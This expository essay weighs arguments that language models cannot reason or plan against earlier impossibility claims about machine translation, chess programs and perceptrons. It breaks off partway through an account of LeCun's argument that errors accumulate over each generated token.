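# Arguments from mechanism that language models cannot plan, reason or become generally intelligent, weighed against earlier failed impossibility claims

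## How language models work and what an argument from mechanism claims

An argument from mechanism concludes that a system cannot have some capability because the way it works lacks something the capability requires. People have made such arguments about machines since the early days of computing; the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel made one in 1960 against fully automatic high-quality translation. Today the usual target is the large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Skeptics note, for instance, that these programs produce text one piece at a time or that they learn by predicting text, and conclude that they cannot plan, reason systematically or become generally intelligent. The strength of such an argument depends on details of the mechanism, so this section describes those first.

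### From text to probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, using a vocabulary that developers fix before they train the model. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reports that one common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and passes the model the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. Because the model never receives the letters, early chat assistants had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) compares this failure to a limit of perception rather than of thought.

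Given a sequence of tokens, the model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, typically around 100,000 of them, as the one that comes next. After "The capital of Germany is", the example in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), a decent model puts most of the probability on "Berlin". Multiplying these next-token probabilities gives the probability of a whole text:

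p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Models that work this way are autoregressive. The equation is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution over texts, including the texts of a novelist who plans every chapter before typing a word. So the factorization alone rules out no pattern of writing. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) states that generating a document by repeated next-token prediction is statistically equivalent to generating the document as a whole. The equation doesn't specify how much computation each conditional probability takes, or whether a real model can do that much.

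Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a fixed number of layers, where a component called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens. The vector for "bat" may start out with features of both animals and sports, then lose the animal features if "baseball" appears earlier in the text. One run from input to next-token probabilities is called a forward pass. The surrounding software then picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the model again. It may always pick the most likely token, or it may draw at random from the distribution, with a setting called temperature controlling how often it draws less likely tokens. A single bad answer is therefore only one output under one setting, and is weaker evidence about the model than people tend to assume.

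Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to maximize the total log-probability the model assigns to the actual next tokens across a huge collection of text. The penalty for each token is −ln of the probability the model gave it. If the next token is "Berlin", a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

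### What developers add afterwards

Every widely used assistant is trained further after pretraining. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of instructions and good responses, and then on human ratings of its output. Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that these later stages change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, rather than adding a removable filter.

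Two further additions matter more for arguments about reasoning. The first is the chain of thought, intermediate text that the model writes before it answers. Each token it writes becomes input to the next forward pass, so the model can store partial results and compute over more steps. Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train models to write better chains. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks which answers are correct, and training makes the chains that led to them more probable. OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, was an early reasoning model of this kind.

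"Next-token prediction" now refers to both an output format and a training objective. Reasoning models keep the output format, since they still produce one token at a time from a probability distribution. But next-token prediction is only the first of their several training objectives. A later one, reinforcement learning on correct answers, does not reward the model for resembling existing text.

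The other addition is the scaffold, or harness, which is the software around the model that builds its prompts, runs the tools it requests, stores notes and calls the model again until the task is finished. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) summarise this in *Agentic Large Language Models* as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness".

### The four premises

Most arguments from mechanism about language models fit one schema:

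1. The system works by mechanism M.
2. M lacks feature F.
3. F is necessary for capability C.
4. Nothing that could be added while it remains the same kind of system supplies F.

Therefore the system cannot do C.

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about how the system works, and people can check them, at least in principle, by examining its internals. Premise 3, the necessity premise, is harder to support than it looks because it covers every possible route to C, including routes nobody has thought of. Premise 4 is the one authors most often leave unstated.

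*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues that next-token training treats an explanation of how to multiply and the question "what is 23 × 17" as unrelated texts to complete, so a model can recite the procedure without ever being able to perform it. A simplified argument of this kind has four premises. A language model emits the digits of a product one at a time (1). It has no means of carrying intermediate sums from one digit to the next (2). Multiplying long numbers requires those sums (3). No transformer trained to predict tokens will learn to carry them (4). The conclusion is that language models cannot multiply long numbers without writing out the steps.

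Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, in effect tested this. They trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers and write the answer from the last digit to the first. Premise 3 holds up well here. Finding the digit at position k requires adding up every product of digit pairs whose positions sum to k, then adding the carry, which depends on all the earlier positions. The results of ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers support the skeptic. The model got under 1% of products right, and a larger model with twelve layers did no better. The digits at the two ends came out correctly, but the middle ones never did. The researchers also recovered the running sum from the network far less accurately than from a model that could multiply.

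They then trained a model with two layers and four attention heads on examples that at first included the written-out intermediate steps. The researchers deleted some of these steps at each round until only the question and the answer remained. This model reached 100% accuracy. Its first layer formed products of digit pairs and stored them at earlier token positions, and its second layer retrieved the ones it needed. In another experiment, they left out the written steps and added a training signal for predicting the running sum, which also worked perfectly. Premise 4 is therefore false for this F and this C, because the successful model is still a transformer that emits one digit after another. The skeptic can still point out that ordinary training got stuck in a poor solution and that the fix was specific to the task, as Bai and colleagues say of their added signal.

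### Five senses of "cannot"

In the multiplication case, the claims that language models can and cannot do it are compatible because "cannot" has at least five meanings, listed here from strongest to weakest.

- *Proved impossible.* A theorem derives the failure from stated assumptions. If a model's output depends only on the last L tokens, then two documents that differ only before that point must get identical next-token probabilities. The proof is airtight, and a scaffold that lets the model search the earlier text falls outside its assumptions.
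- *Impossible for this architecture.* No setting of the weights would do the job. One working set of weights refutes the claim, which is what happened with four-digit multiplication.
- *Impossible with this training.* Suitable weights exist but the training procedure does not find them. This describes the small models under ordinary fine-tuning. Even here size may matter in ways that are hard to foresee, since Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a fine-tuned model with two billion parameters levelled off at 95%.
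- *Impractical.* The method would work, at a price in data, computing or time that nobody will pay.
- *Not done so far.* This is a report about the record up to some date.

Evidence that establishes a weaker sense is not enough to establish a stronger one. Even a dramatic benchmark failure shows only that a certain model failed under certain conditions, and anyone who uses it to support the second or third sense also needs an argument about the mechanism. Only the first two senses are strictly impossibility claims about a kind of system. The third can become one if "this training" covers everything that developers might reasonably try, but the claim then goes far beyond the experiment behind it.

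### Which system is under judgment

The same argument can be sound about a forward pass but unsound about the product that people use. A model that cannot multiply two eight-digit numbers in a single pass may succeed if it writes out the partial products, and a calculator removes the difficulty. Lin points out that adding tools changes the system while leaving the predictor unchanged, and cites GeneGPT, which connects Codex, an OpenAI model, to public genetics databases. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

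A skeptic can reply that the calculator did the multiplication and the databases stored the information, which seems right for those capabilities. The reply has less force when the disputed capability is deciding what to look up or which calculation to run, because the model does that part. People need to settle what counts as "the same kind of system" in premise 4 before they look at the results. Otherwise, a skeptic can always win by saying that every successful addition to the model makes it a different kind of system, and an enthusiast can always win by crediting the model with whatever its tools achieved.

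### What performance can and cannot test

Some arguments from mechanism lead to capability claims, which are about what a system can do, so its performance is directly relevant to them. If "cannot reason" means being unable to solve new problems that take many dependent steps, then the gold-medal-level results of language models at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which Keller and Eisenmann mention, are evidence against the claim. Other arguments lead to constitutive claims, which are about whether the performance is *really* reasoning or understanding, and even a perfect score may not be evidence against these.

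Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, gives a careful argument of the second type, with a little of the first. He treats a language model as a Markov kernel, a fixed map from a context of limited length to probabilities for the next token. Training fits this map to the statistics of text and does not enforce logical rules. He argues that output that looks logical reflects regularities in the data. He also gives measures of how closely a model approaches logic, including how much its predictions shift when someone rewords a prompt without changing its logical content, and how much probability it gives to a conclusion that follows by a valid rule.

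Højer adds that these measures, which resemble the start of a capability test, would show only how stable the map is. He accepts that longer chains of thought raise benchmark scores, but he counts this as more accurate "inference", not as reasoning, so no score could count against him. This is a legitimate way to use the word "reasoning", with a long philosophical tradition behind it, but it doesn't predict any particular failure.

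His point that nothing guarantees logical consistency is the one with practical consequences. It is true, but it is also true of people, who more readily judge an argument valid when they like its conclusion. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) note in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that language models show the same bias. The Markov description itself excludes little. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 to the power 500,000 possible contexts. An ordinary laptop also has finitely many states, and its next state depends on its current one and its input.

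### "It only predicts the next token"

The shortest and most popular argument from mechanism is that a language model only predicts the next token, so it cannot reason. This argument consists of only premise 1 and the conclusion of the schema, with no claim about which feature the model lacks. One could add, for example, that the model lacks an inner workspace, a representation of the world or the ability to look ahead, but each addition makes a different argument that needs its own evidence. Without such a claim, the argument depends on the assumption that a system trained on a simple task must work in a simple way.

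The neuroscientist David Marr's levels of description help explain what goes wrong here. He held that any information-processing system can be described at three levels: the problem it solves (the computational level), the representations and procedures it uses to solve it (the algorithmic level), and the physical parts that carry out the procedures (the implementation level). A description at one level seldom determines the description at another. Knowing that a cash register adds prices, for example, does not tell us whether it adds in decimal or binary, or with gears or transistors. Ku and colleagues place a language model's training objective at the computational level, but whether the model reasons is, on most understandings of the word, a question about the algorithmic level. The multiplication model that failed and the one that succeeded could share an architecture, and by the end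 of training they were being trained on the same task in the same format, yet they contained different procedures.

Keller and Eisenmann say it is a misconception to infer that a system's processing is unsophisticated because its objective is simple. They oppose the view of David Leslie, who wrote in 2023 that language models "stitch together vectorized symbol strings based on the probabilities of their co-occurrence" and concluded that the models lack basic capacities for semantics. They point to evolution, where the simple pressures to stay alive and reproduce led to animals that defend territory and form social bonds. They argue that a system under pressure to predict text may likewise acquire intermediate goals and procedures that are not part of its objective.

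The analogy alone shows only that such a thing can happen. Evidence that it did happen has to come from inside a model, and Keller and Eisenmann cite some. Researchers traced the internal features that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku used to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The trace showed a step from Dallas to Texas and then one from Texas to Austin. This is only two steps, and the method takes a lot of hand labelling and works for only some prompts. Still, one clear case refutes the claim that a model with this training *cannot* combine facts in steps, though it does not show how often or how reliably models do so.

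The shortcut is also weak because "predict the next token" covers a huge range of tasks. Grzankowski and colleagues point out in *Deflating Deflationism* that completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic exercise as well as a prediction. They allow that a model might fail to learn logic from such examples, but argue that the objective doesn't entail that it will fail. They also concede that the objective offers a rival explanation when a model describes experiences, because a model trained on people's descriptions of their experiences would produce such descriptions whether or not it had any experiences.

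Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, add that a next-token predictor acquires a new function when developers optimize it in later training stages to answer questions. They compare this to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started optimizing it for play. Their argument rebuts the claim that language models only predict the next token, but it gives no reason to think that the new function includes reasoning.

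Generating one token at a time also does not limit a model to looking one token ahead. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* shows that if a test can tell stretches of a model's output from real text, that test can be used to lower the model's next-token loss. A model whose loss could not be lowered this way would therefore pass such tests on whole passages. The result does not show that training reaches a loss that low, and the small multiplication models got stuck well short of it.

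### What the objective does make likely

The training objective does not settle what a model can do, but it still matters. Thomas McCoy and his co-workers reasoned in 2023 that a system shaped by text prediction should do better when the correct answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. Ku and colleagues summarize the results, in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" far more often. It decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. Few people would have guessed these failures from the model's successes, but McCoy and his co-workers found them by thinking about the mechanism.

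The prediction also held, in a weaker form, for a model trained differently. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on an early version of o1. It did much better than its predecessors, especially on unusual versions of common tasks. It scored 99.9% at forming acronyms from the second letters of words, against 100% for the ordinary first-letter version, though it used many more thinking tokens. On ciphers, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. McCoy and colleagues conclude that we must consider every kind of optimization a system has undergone, including both next-word prediction and reinforcement learning.

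Both sets of figures come from models that are now old, and they may be a poor guide to current error rates. The finding bears on arguments from mechanism because a true premise about training led to a correct prediction of where errors would cluster, and further training then reduced the errors without removing the pattern. This supports such arguments much more than their critics sometimes allow, but it falls well short of showing that models "cannot" do something, except in the weakest of the five senses.

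## Earlier arguments that machines could not translate, play chess or learn

A few experiments settled the argument about multiplication. Some older arguments from mechanism stayed unresolved for decades, but it is now fairly clear which premise of each was wrong. The best known concern translation, chess and simple neural networks. All of them are better than their reputations suggest, and they did not all fail for the same reason.

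### The box in the pen

In the 1950s, governments paid for research into machine translation, much of it on translating from Russian. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, estimated that the United States spent about $1.5 million on this research in 1958 and had about 150 people working on it. Some of them expected that computers would soon translate scientific Russian without human help. Bar-Hillel, one of the first researchers in the field, told them to give up that goal. His main argument is in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*.

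Bar-Hillel bases the argument on one sentence, "The box was in the pen." In the context he gives, a boy has just found the toy box he was looking for. Bar-Hillel assumes that "pen" has only two senses, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. He claims that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to pick the enclosure. English readers pick it at once, because they know roughly how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are.

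Bar-Hillel was arguing against Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had launched much of the research. Weaver suggested that a machine could work out the sense of a word from the N words on either side of it, if N was large enough. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the text, and that a machine with a whole book in its memory would still lack that knowledge. He also showed that neighbouring words can mislead. A program that uses "inkstand" to choose the writing sense of "pen" in "The pen was in the inkstand" will wrongly choose the same sense in "The inkstand was in the pen".

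Colleagues who heard the argument asked why nobody could give the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel answered that the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows there are eight chairs in a room also knows there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on forever. People infer such facts when they need them rather than storing them, and he knew of no serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

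In the four-premise schema, the argument runs as follows.

1. A translation program applies a dictionary and rules, written by people, to the words of a text.
2. It has no knowledge of the world, such as the relative sizes of things.
3. Choosing the right sense of some words requires that knowledge.
4. Nobody can supply it, because the facts are endless and there is no known way to make a machine infer them as people do.

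Bar-Hillel was inconsistent about how strong his claim was. In the appendix, he called fully automatic high-quality translation out of the question for the foreseeable future, but in the main survey he claimed something close to a proof that it is unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". *Bar Hillel and Machine Translation* (Nirenburg, 1996) quotes another paper in which he wrote that machine translation would "never approach" the quality of qualified human translators. His standard was reasonable, since he asked only for the work of an average qualified translator, mistakes included. He also admitted that he had no idea how often sentences like his example occur, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. But he argued that as long as they occur sometimes, a person has to check the output.

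The survey hints at how the argument would fail. Bar-Hillel wrote that the translation group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) would have to study learning machines if it kept aiming at full automation. He did not believe that programs unable to learn, in a sophisticated sense, would ever translate consistently well. In his conclusion, he set aside "speculations" about a breakthrough from learning machines, choosing not to examine the gap he had found in his fourth premise.

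### From rules to language models

For about thirty years, his pessimism looked justified. Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, trace successive translation methods through a similar example: "He saw her duck. She was afraid of the football hitting her." A rule-based system such as SYSTRAN, in use since the 1960s, analyses the grammar of the first sentence and finds two readings, one with a bird and one with a woman lowering her head. Its rules do not take account of the next sentence, which mentions the football, so it may default to the bird.

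Around 1990, researchers at IBM tried a different approach and estimated translations from statistics. For a source sentence s, their method looks for the target sentence t that maximizes

P(s | t) · P(t)

The first factor measures how well t matches s, and is estimated from large collections of texts paired with their translations. The second is a language model, which measures how plausible t is as a sentence of the target language, though early language models conditioned each word on only a few words before it. In Centrone and colleagues' example for French, the word "football" near "duck" raises the probability of the verb meaning "to lower oneself" to 0.9 and leaves 0.1 for the noun meaning the bird.

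Bar-Hillel had warned against letting programs choose between translations on frequency alone. He wanted them to offer a human editor several renderings instead. Thirty-six years later, Nirenburg also doubted that statistics would be enough, because he expected statistical methods to fail on something as open-ended as language and thought there might be too few translated texts. His own group was building models of world knowledge by hand, sensibly reasoning that even an incomplete encyclopedia is useful. But he also noted that the best chess programs of the time had little knowledge of strategy and beat those that had more, and he wondered whether the same would happen in translation.

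Commercial translation services began switching to neural networks around 2016, and general-purpose language models followed. In a transformer, attention lets the vector for "pen" take in information from "toy box" two sentences earlier. The weights that control this mixing are learned from enormous amounts of text. Nobody had to write the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel thought a translation program would need, because the text contains a great deal of indirect evidence about what fits inside what. Weaver's idea of looking at N words on either side was closer to the solution than Bar-Hillel thought, provided that N is large and the machine has first been trained on other text.

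The fourth premise therefore failed, though it took more than half a century. Whether the third failed too depends on what counts as knowledge of relative sizes. If it means any stored information that lets a system translate "pen" correctly, the premise may well be true, since the inkstand sentences show that associations between words are not enough in general. (They might be enough for the original passage, where "toy" suggests children, so that passage is weaker evidence for the premise.) If it means what a person learns from handling boxes, then good translations show that a system can translate the word without it. Someone may still insist that the system does not *understand* "pen", as the philosopher John Searle did about programs in general with his Chinese Room thought experiment, but that is a constitutive claim rather than a capability claim like Bar-Hillel's.

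It is not fully settled whether machines now meet his standard. Centrone and colleagues cite a comparison in which networks built specifically for translation often beat ChatGPT on short and medium-length texts but lost to it on longer ones. Translation into English generally went better than translation out of it. The organisers' report on the 2024 round of the field's main annual competition is titled *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet*. Models have improved since then. They probably do at least as well as an average qualified translator on ordinary prose in widely used languages, but not in every language or on every kind of text. Careful users still have a person check important translations.

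Bar-Hillel warned that if a program produced smooth, grammatical text that was wrong 5% of the time, readers would have few clues to which parts were wrong. He doubted that machines of his day could produce such text at all. Modern systems can, and the difficulty of spotting their errors is still one of the main practical problems with them.

### Dreyfus and the undefended rook

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a broader argument in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He began with a prediction that was easy to criticize. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but in 1960 the chess program he had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice.

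Dreyfus thought that such programs lacked three human abilities. The first is fringe consciousness, taking account of information without attending to it, as when people notice a clock's ticking only once it stops. The second is insight, seeing what is essential in a problem and ignoring what is accidental. The third is tolerance of ambiguity, which lets people settle on a meaning from context without first listing all the possible meanings. According to a review of his work in The New York Review of Books, Dreyfus believed that solving problems requires these abilities and that a computer cannot reproduce or imitate them.

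Dreyfus's main evidence for fringe consciousness comes from a chess player thinking aloud. The player says he notices an undefended rook, then works through moves that might exploit it. Dreyfus calls working through moves "counting out" and says this is all a program does. He asks how the player came to notice the rook. Checking every piece and all its possible defenders would take too many steps, because players seem to consider fewer than 100 positions per move. Dreyfus concludes that cues from all over the board, which the player was not attending to, made that area look promising. He calls this "zeroing in".

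Applied to chess, his argument has these premises.

1. A chess program counts out sequences of moves, using rules of thumb to skip some of them.
2. It cannot zero in on the part of the board that matters.
3. Good chess requires zeroing in, because the number of sequences grows exponentially with each move that the program looks ahead.
4. No program for a digital computer can supply this ability.

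Dreyfus wrote in 1965, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess." He was describing the programs of the time. People often credit him with predicting that computers would never play good chess, which is not quite what he wrote. But he did place chess in a class of activities where significant progress would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, with the human brain as the only existing prototype, and he wrote that the boundary of what programs could do "is near". His 1972 book had a less guarded title, *What Computers Can't Do*.

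### The game against Mac Hack

In 1967 Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt. The program won easily. A computing newsletter printed the moves, and its only comment was Dreyfus's earlier remark about amateur chess. Dreyfus objected that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, replied with a dilemma. If Dreyfus says that Mac Hack is not a significant development because it merely plays decent tournament chess, then the limit he sets on machines lies beyond what most people can do, and researchers who hope for ordinary human competence are not deluding themselves. If he says that it is significant, then his way of locating that limit has already failed once, and he needs to explain why anyone should trust it elsewhere. The memo is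 rude and Papert was defending his own field, but Dreyfus seems to have no good answer to the dilemma.

The most useful point in the memo is Papert's observation that an engineer can learn nothing from introspection about how a machine must work to get the same result as a person. We can't learn much about our own brains that way either, since nobody who looks at a blue sky sees the separate receptors in the retina. Papert adds that Dreyfus asked whether computers can play chess, when he should have asked how well a computer of a given size can play.

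Dreyfus accepted that programs could play good checkers (draughts) by counting out possible moves, but he thought chess was different in kind. By Papert's figures, a player has about 30 legal moves in a typical chess position and 7 in a checkers position, so looking n moves ahead produces 30ⁿ sequences in chess and 7ⁿ in checkers. The number grows exponentially in both games, but faster in chess. At six moves, it is 729 million for chess and about 118,000 for checkers, and checkers passes 729 million at the eleventh move. How far a program can look ahead depends on its speed and on how many sequences it can safely ignore.

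A chess program can ignore most of the possible positions. In the basic method, called minimax search, the program generates moves, replies and further replies to a fixed depth. A formula scores the final positions, mainly by adding up the value of the pieces. The program then works backwards, assuming that each side will choose its best move. A refinement called alpha-beta pruning skips the remaining replies to a move once one reply shows that the move is worse than an alternative. If the program examines the best moves first, a six-move search needs only about 54,000 final positions instead of 729 million, and it reaches the same decision.

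Dreyfus had written that every existing rule of thumb either threw away some possibly good moves or left the risk of exponential growth. Alpha-beta pruning, which programmers were already using in the early 1960s, throws away nothing that could change the result of the search, but the search still grows exponentially, with about half the exponent in the best case. His statement was therefore not exactly wrong, but he did not consider that faster computers might make the remaining growth manageable. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining around 200 million positions per second, or about 36 billion in three minutes, compared with the fewer than 100 that a person considers.

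Premise 3 was the one that failed, in 1967 for amateur play and in 1997 for championship play. Dreyfus may have been right about how people play chess, and Deep Blue's victory is not evidence against his description of the player who noticed the rook. But zeroing in is necessary only for players who, like people, can examine few positions.

Later programs also cast doubt on premise 4. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned from games against itself to estimate which moves are worth examining. It searched tens of thousands of positions per second and beat a leading conventional program that searched tens of millions. Its neural network, which runs on digital hardware, picks out promising moves from the whole board at once, and so does at least part of what Dreyfus attributed to fringe consciousness. This does not settle whether the program has anything like the player's experience.

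### What Dreyfus got right

Dreyfus should be judged on more than chess, because his main target was symbolic AI, the programme of getting intelligence from explicit rules that operate on symbols. He noticed problems there that people in the field tended to explain away. One example comes from the General Problem Solver, a program that Newell, Shaw and Simon offered as a model of human thinking. When Newell and Simon compared its steps with those of a person working on a logic problem, they found that the person had gone back and corrected an earlier step, and that nothing in the program corresponded to this. They suggested giving the program some hindsight about its past actions. Dreyfus pointed out that a program that had to recheck every past step each time would get nowhere, so the person must have had some way of knowing which step to revisit.

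Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call Dreyfus's analysis "astoundingly prescient" for its time. They credit him with seeing how much trouble ambiguity and context would cause, and with spotting a cycle of early success, grand claims and disappointment. They say he was often right for the right reasons, even though he was an outsider whom experts had good grounds to ignore. In their view, his main error was making his predictions too extreme. They also dismiss his later statement that he had never called any achievement of AI impossible, because the 1965 paper strongly suggests a limit to what AI could achieve.

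That verdict seems about right, although it is generous on chess. Armstrong and colleagues count Dreyfus's prediction that decent chess computers were still a long way off as correct, but Mac Hack was playing in tournaments within two years. He was right about language for longer. Hand-written rules never coped well with ambiguity. Centrone and colleagues argue that later methods made progress because they took in more of the context and learned from how people use words, which is close to what Dreyfus thought was missing. They conclude that the success of language models in translation puts his critique in question, "at least from a purely behaviourist perspective". Dreyfus had called for research into non-digital machines, but the programs that replaced symbolic AI, though loosely inspired by the brain, still ran on digital computers.

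### One layer and many

Papert had accused Dreyfus of treating the failure of one algorithm as a sign that no algorithm would work. A year later, Papert and his MIT colleague Marvin Minsky published *Perceptrons* (1969), and critics have accused them of a similar mistake ever since. The charge is only partly fair, because most of the book consists of theorems.

The perceptron was a type of neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. Its main component, the threshold unit, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total is greater than a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. If some set of weights classifies all the examples correctly, Rosenblatt's training procedure is guaranteed to find such a set.

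For some tasks, no such weights exist. The simplest is exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A unit with weights w₁ and w₂ would have to satisfy four inequalities:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > θ.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > θ.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the two middle inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Because θ is not negative, 2θ is at least as large as θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the last inequality, so no values of w₁, w₂ and θ satisfy all the inequalities, whatever training procedure is used.

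Minsky and Papert proved more general results about perceptrons whose inputs are pictures made of black and white points. Each unit in the first stage receives at most k points, and a single threshold unit weighs the first stage's outputs. Such a machine can compute parity, meaning whether the number of black points is odd, only if at least one first-stage unit receives all n points in the picture.

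Minsky and Papert's proof uses the fact that parity depends only on how many points are black, not on which ones. They averaged the weighted sum over all rearrangements of the points, which turns it into a polynomial in m, the number of black points, of degree at most k. To compute parity, this polynomial must cross the threshold each time m goes up by one, from 0 to n, which makes n crossings. A polynomial that crosses a level n times has degree at least n, so k is at least n. Exclusive-or is parity for two points.

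They proved a related result for connectedness, which is whether all the black points form a single piece. For any fixed limit on the number of points each unit takes as input, the machine fails at some picture size. This weakened the hope of recognising whole figures by adding up evidence from small patches.

These theorems still hold, and they are impossibility claims in the strongest sense. But they apply to machines with a single layer of adjustable weights, and adding a layer lets a network compute exclusive-or. One unit can detect that at least one input is 1, another that both are, and a third can fire when the first condition holds without the second. Minsky and Papert knew this, but nobody had a good way to train such a network, because Rosenblatt's procedure did not show how to adjust weights in earlier layers.

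Minsky and Papert openly presented their view of networks with many layers as a guess. They saw no reason to suppose that the perceptron's virtues would carry over to such networks, and wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". But they called confirming or rejecting this judgment an important research problem, and allowed that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem for them.

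The full argument against neural networks fits the schema in four steps: (1) a perceptron weighs evidence from units that each cover part of a picture; (2) it has no stage for combining that evidence before the final weighing; (3) parity and connectedness require such a stage; and (4) adding more layers will not produce a machine that learns anything interesting. Other people drew this argument from *Perceptrons* more confidently than Minsky and Papert did. Theorems support the first three steps, but the fourth rests on Minsky and Papert's intuition and on the lack of a training method in 1969.

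The argument failed in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, versions of which others had worked out earlier. They replaced the sudden step at the threshold with a smooth curve, so that a slight change to any weight changes the output slightly. The chain rule of calculus then gives the effect of each weight on the error, working back from the last layer to the first. Training changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. With this method, small networks learned exclusive-or and parity.

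No one has proved the convergence theorem that Minsky and Papert imagined, at least not in the form they had in mind. Backpropagation has no general guarantee like Rosenblatt's and can settle on poor solutions, as it did for the small transformers that failed at multiplication, but it works well often enough to be useful. When a new edition of *Perceptrons* came out in 1988, Minsky and Papert doubted that successes on small problems would carry over to large ones. This was reasonable at the time, and it took about another 25 years of faster computers and larger collections of data to answer them. Also in 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected that neural networks could not explain why people who can think one thought can also think closely related ones.

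### What the three cases share, and where they differ

In each case, the critics' description of the mechanism was largely correct. Translation programs in 1960 had no information about the sizes of objects, chess programs in 1965 did not zero in on anything, and a single-layer perceptron cannot compute parity unless one of its units takes input from the whole image. The critics were wrong about methods that nobody had yet tried or made to work.

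The critics could also see some of these routes. Bar-Hillel mentioned learning machines, and Minsky and Papert mentioned the possibility of a training method with a guarantee. Dreyfus knew that counting out moves had produced strong checkers programs, but argued that chess was too large for the same method. They judged these routes unpromising or irrelevant without much evidence either way.

However, a different kind of development proved each of these arguments wrong. Chess needed better search and faster machines, which were improvements on what programmers already had. Translation needed programs that learn. Larger dictionaries and more rules did not make rule-based translation succeed, although someone generalizing from chess would have expected them to. Multilayer networks needed a new way of training familiar units, and only later a great deal of computing power.

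A defender of Bar-Hillel can point out that nobody achieved fully automatic high-quality translation with hand-written rules. On this reading, his argument was sound for the systems he knew and failed only where he extended it to every "imaginable" program. Minsky and Papert's theorems still hold. Dreyfus's argument about chess is harder to defend, because Deep Blue won by counting out possible moves, the approach he had declared inadequate.

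The claims also varied in how long they held, from two years for Dreyfus's doubts about amateur chess to 17 for the judgment about many layers and more than 50 for Bar-Hillel's claim. An argument that would hold for 50 years was very good advice for anyone choosing a research project in 1960, even if Bar-Hillel was wrong to write "altogether". He recommended that machines and human editors share the work, and people got usable translations from computers that way for most of the following decades.

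The three cases are also not independent. Dreyfus quoted Bar-Hillel's survey as evidence that AI had stalled, so both arguments rest partly on the same disappointing results. Papert recognised that Dreyfus was generalising from the algorithms he happened to know, but later published a guess about many-layered networks when nobody knew a good algorithm for training them.

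## The argument that errors accumulate with every word

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, put one of the best-known arguments from mechanism on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" (an LLM is a large language model). The slide belongs to a talk he gave at a New York University debate in March 2023. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and that the answer never gets back. Then the probability that an answer of n tokens is still right at the end is

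P(right) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens, about one paragraph, is right 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens is right about 0.004% of the time. A better model with e at 0.001 only delays the decline, since its chance of being right still falls to 37% by 1,000 tokens.

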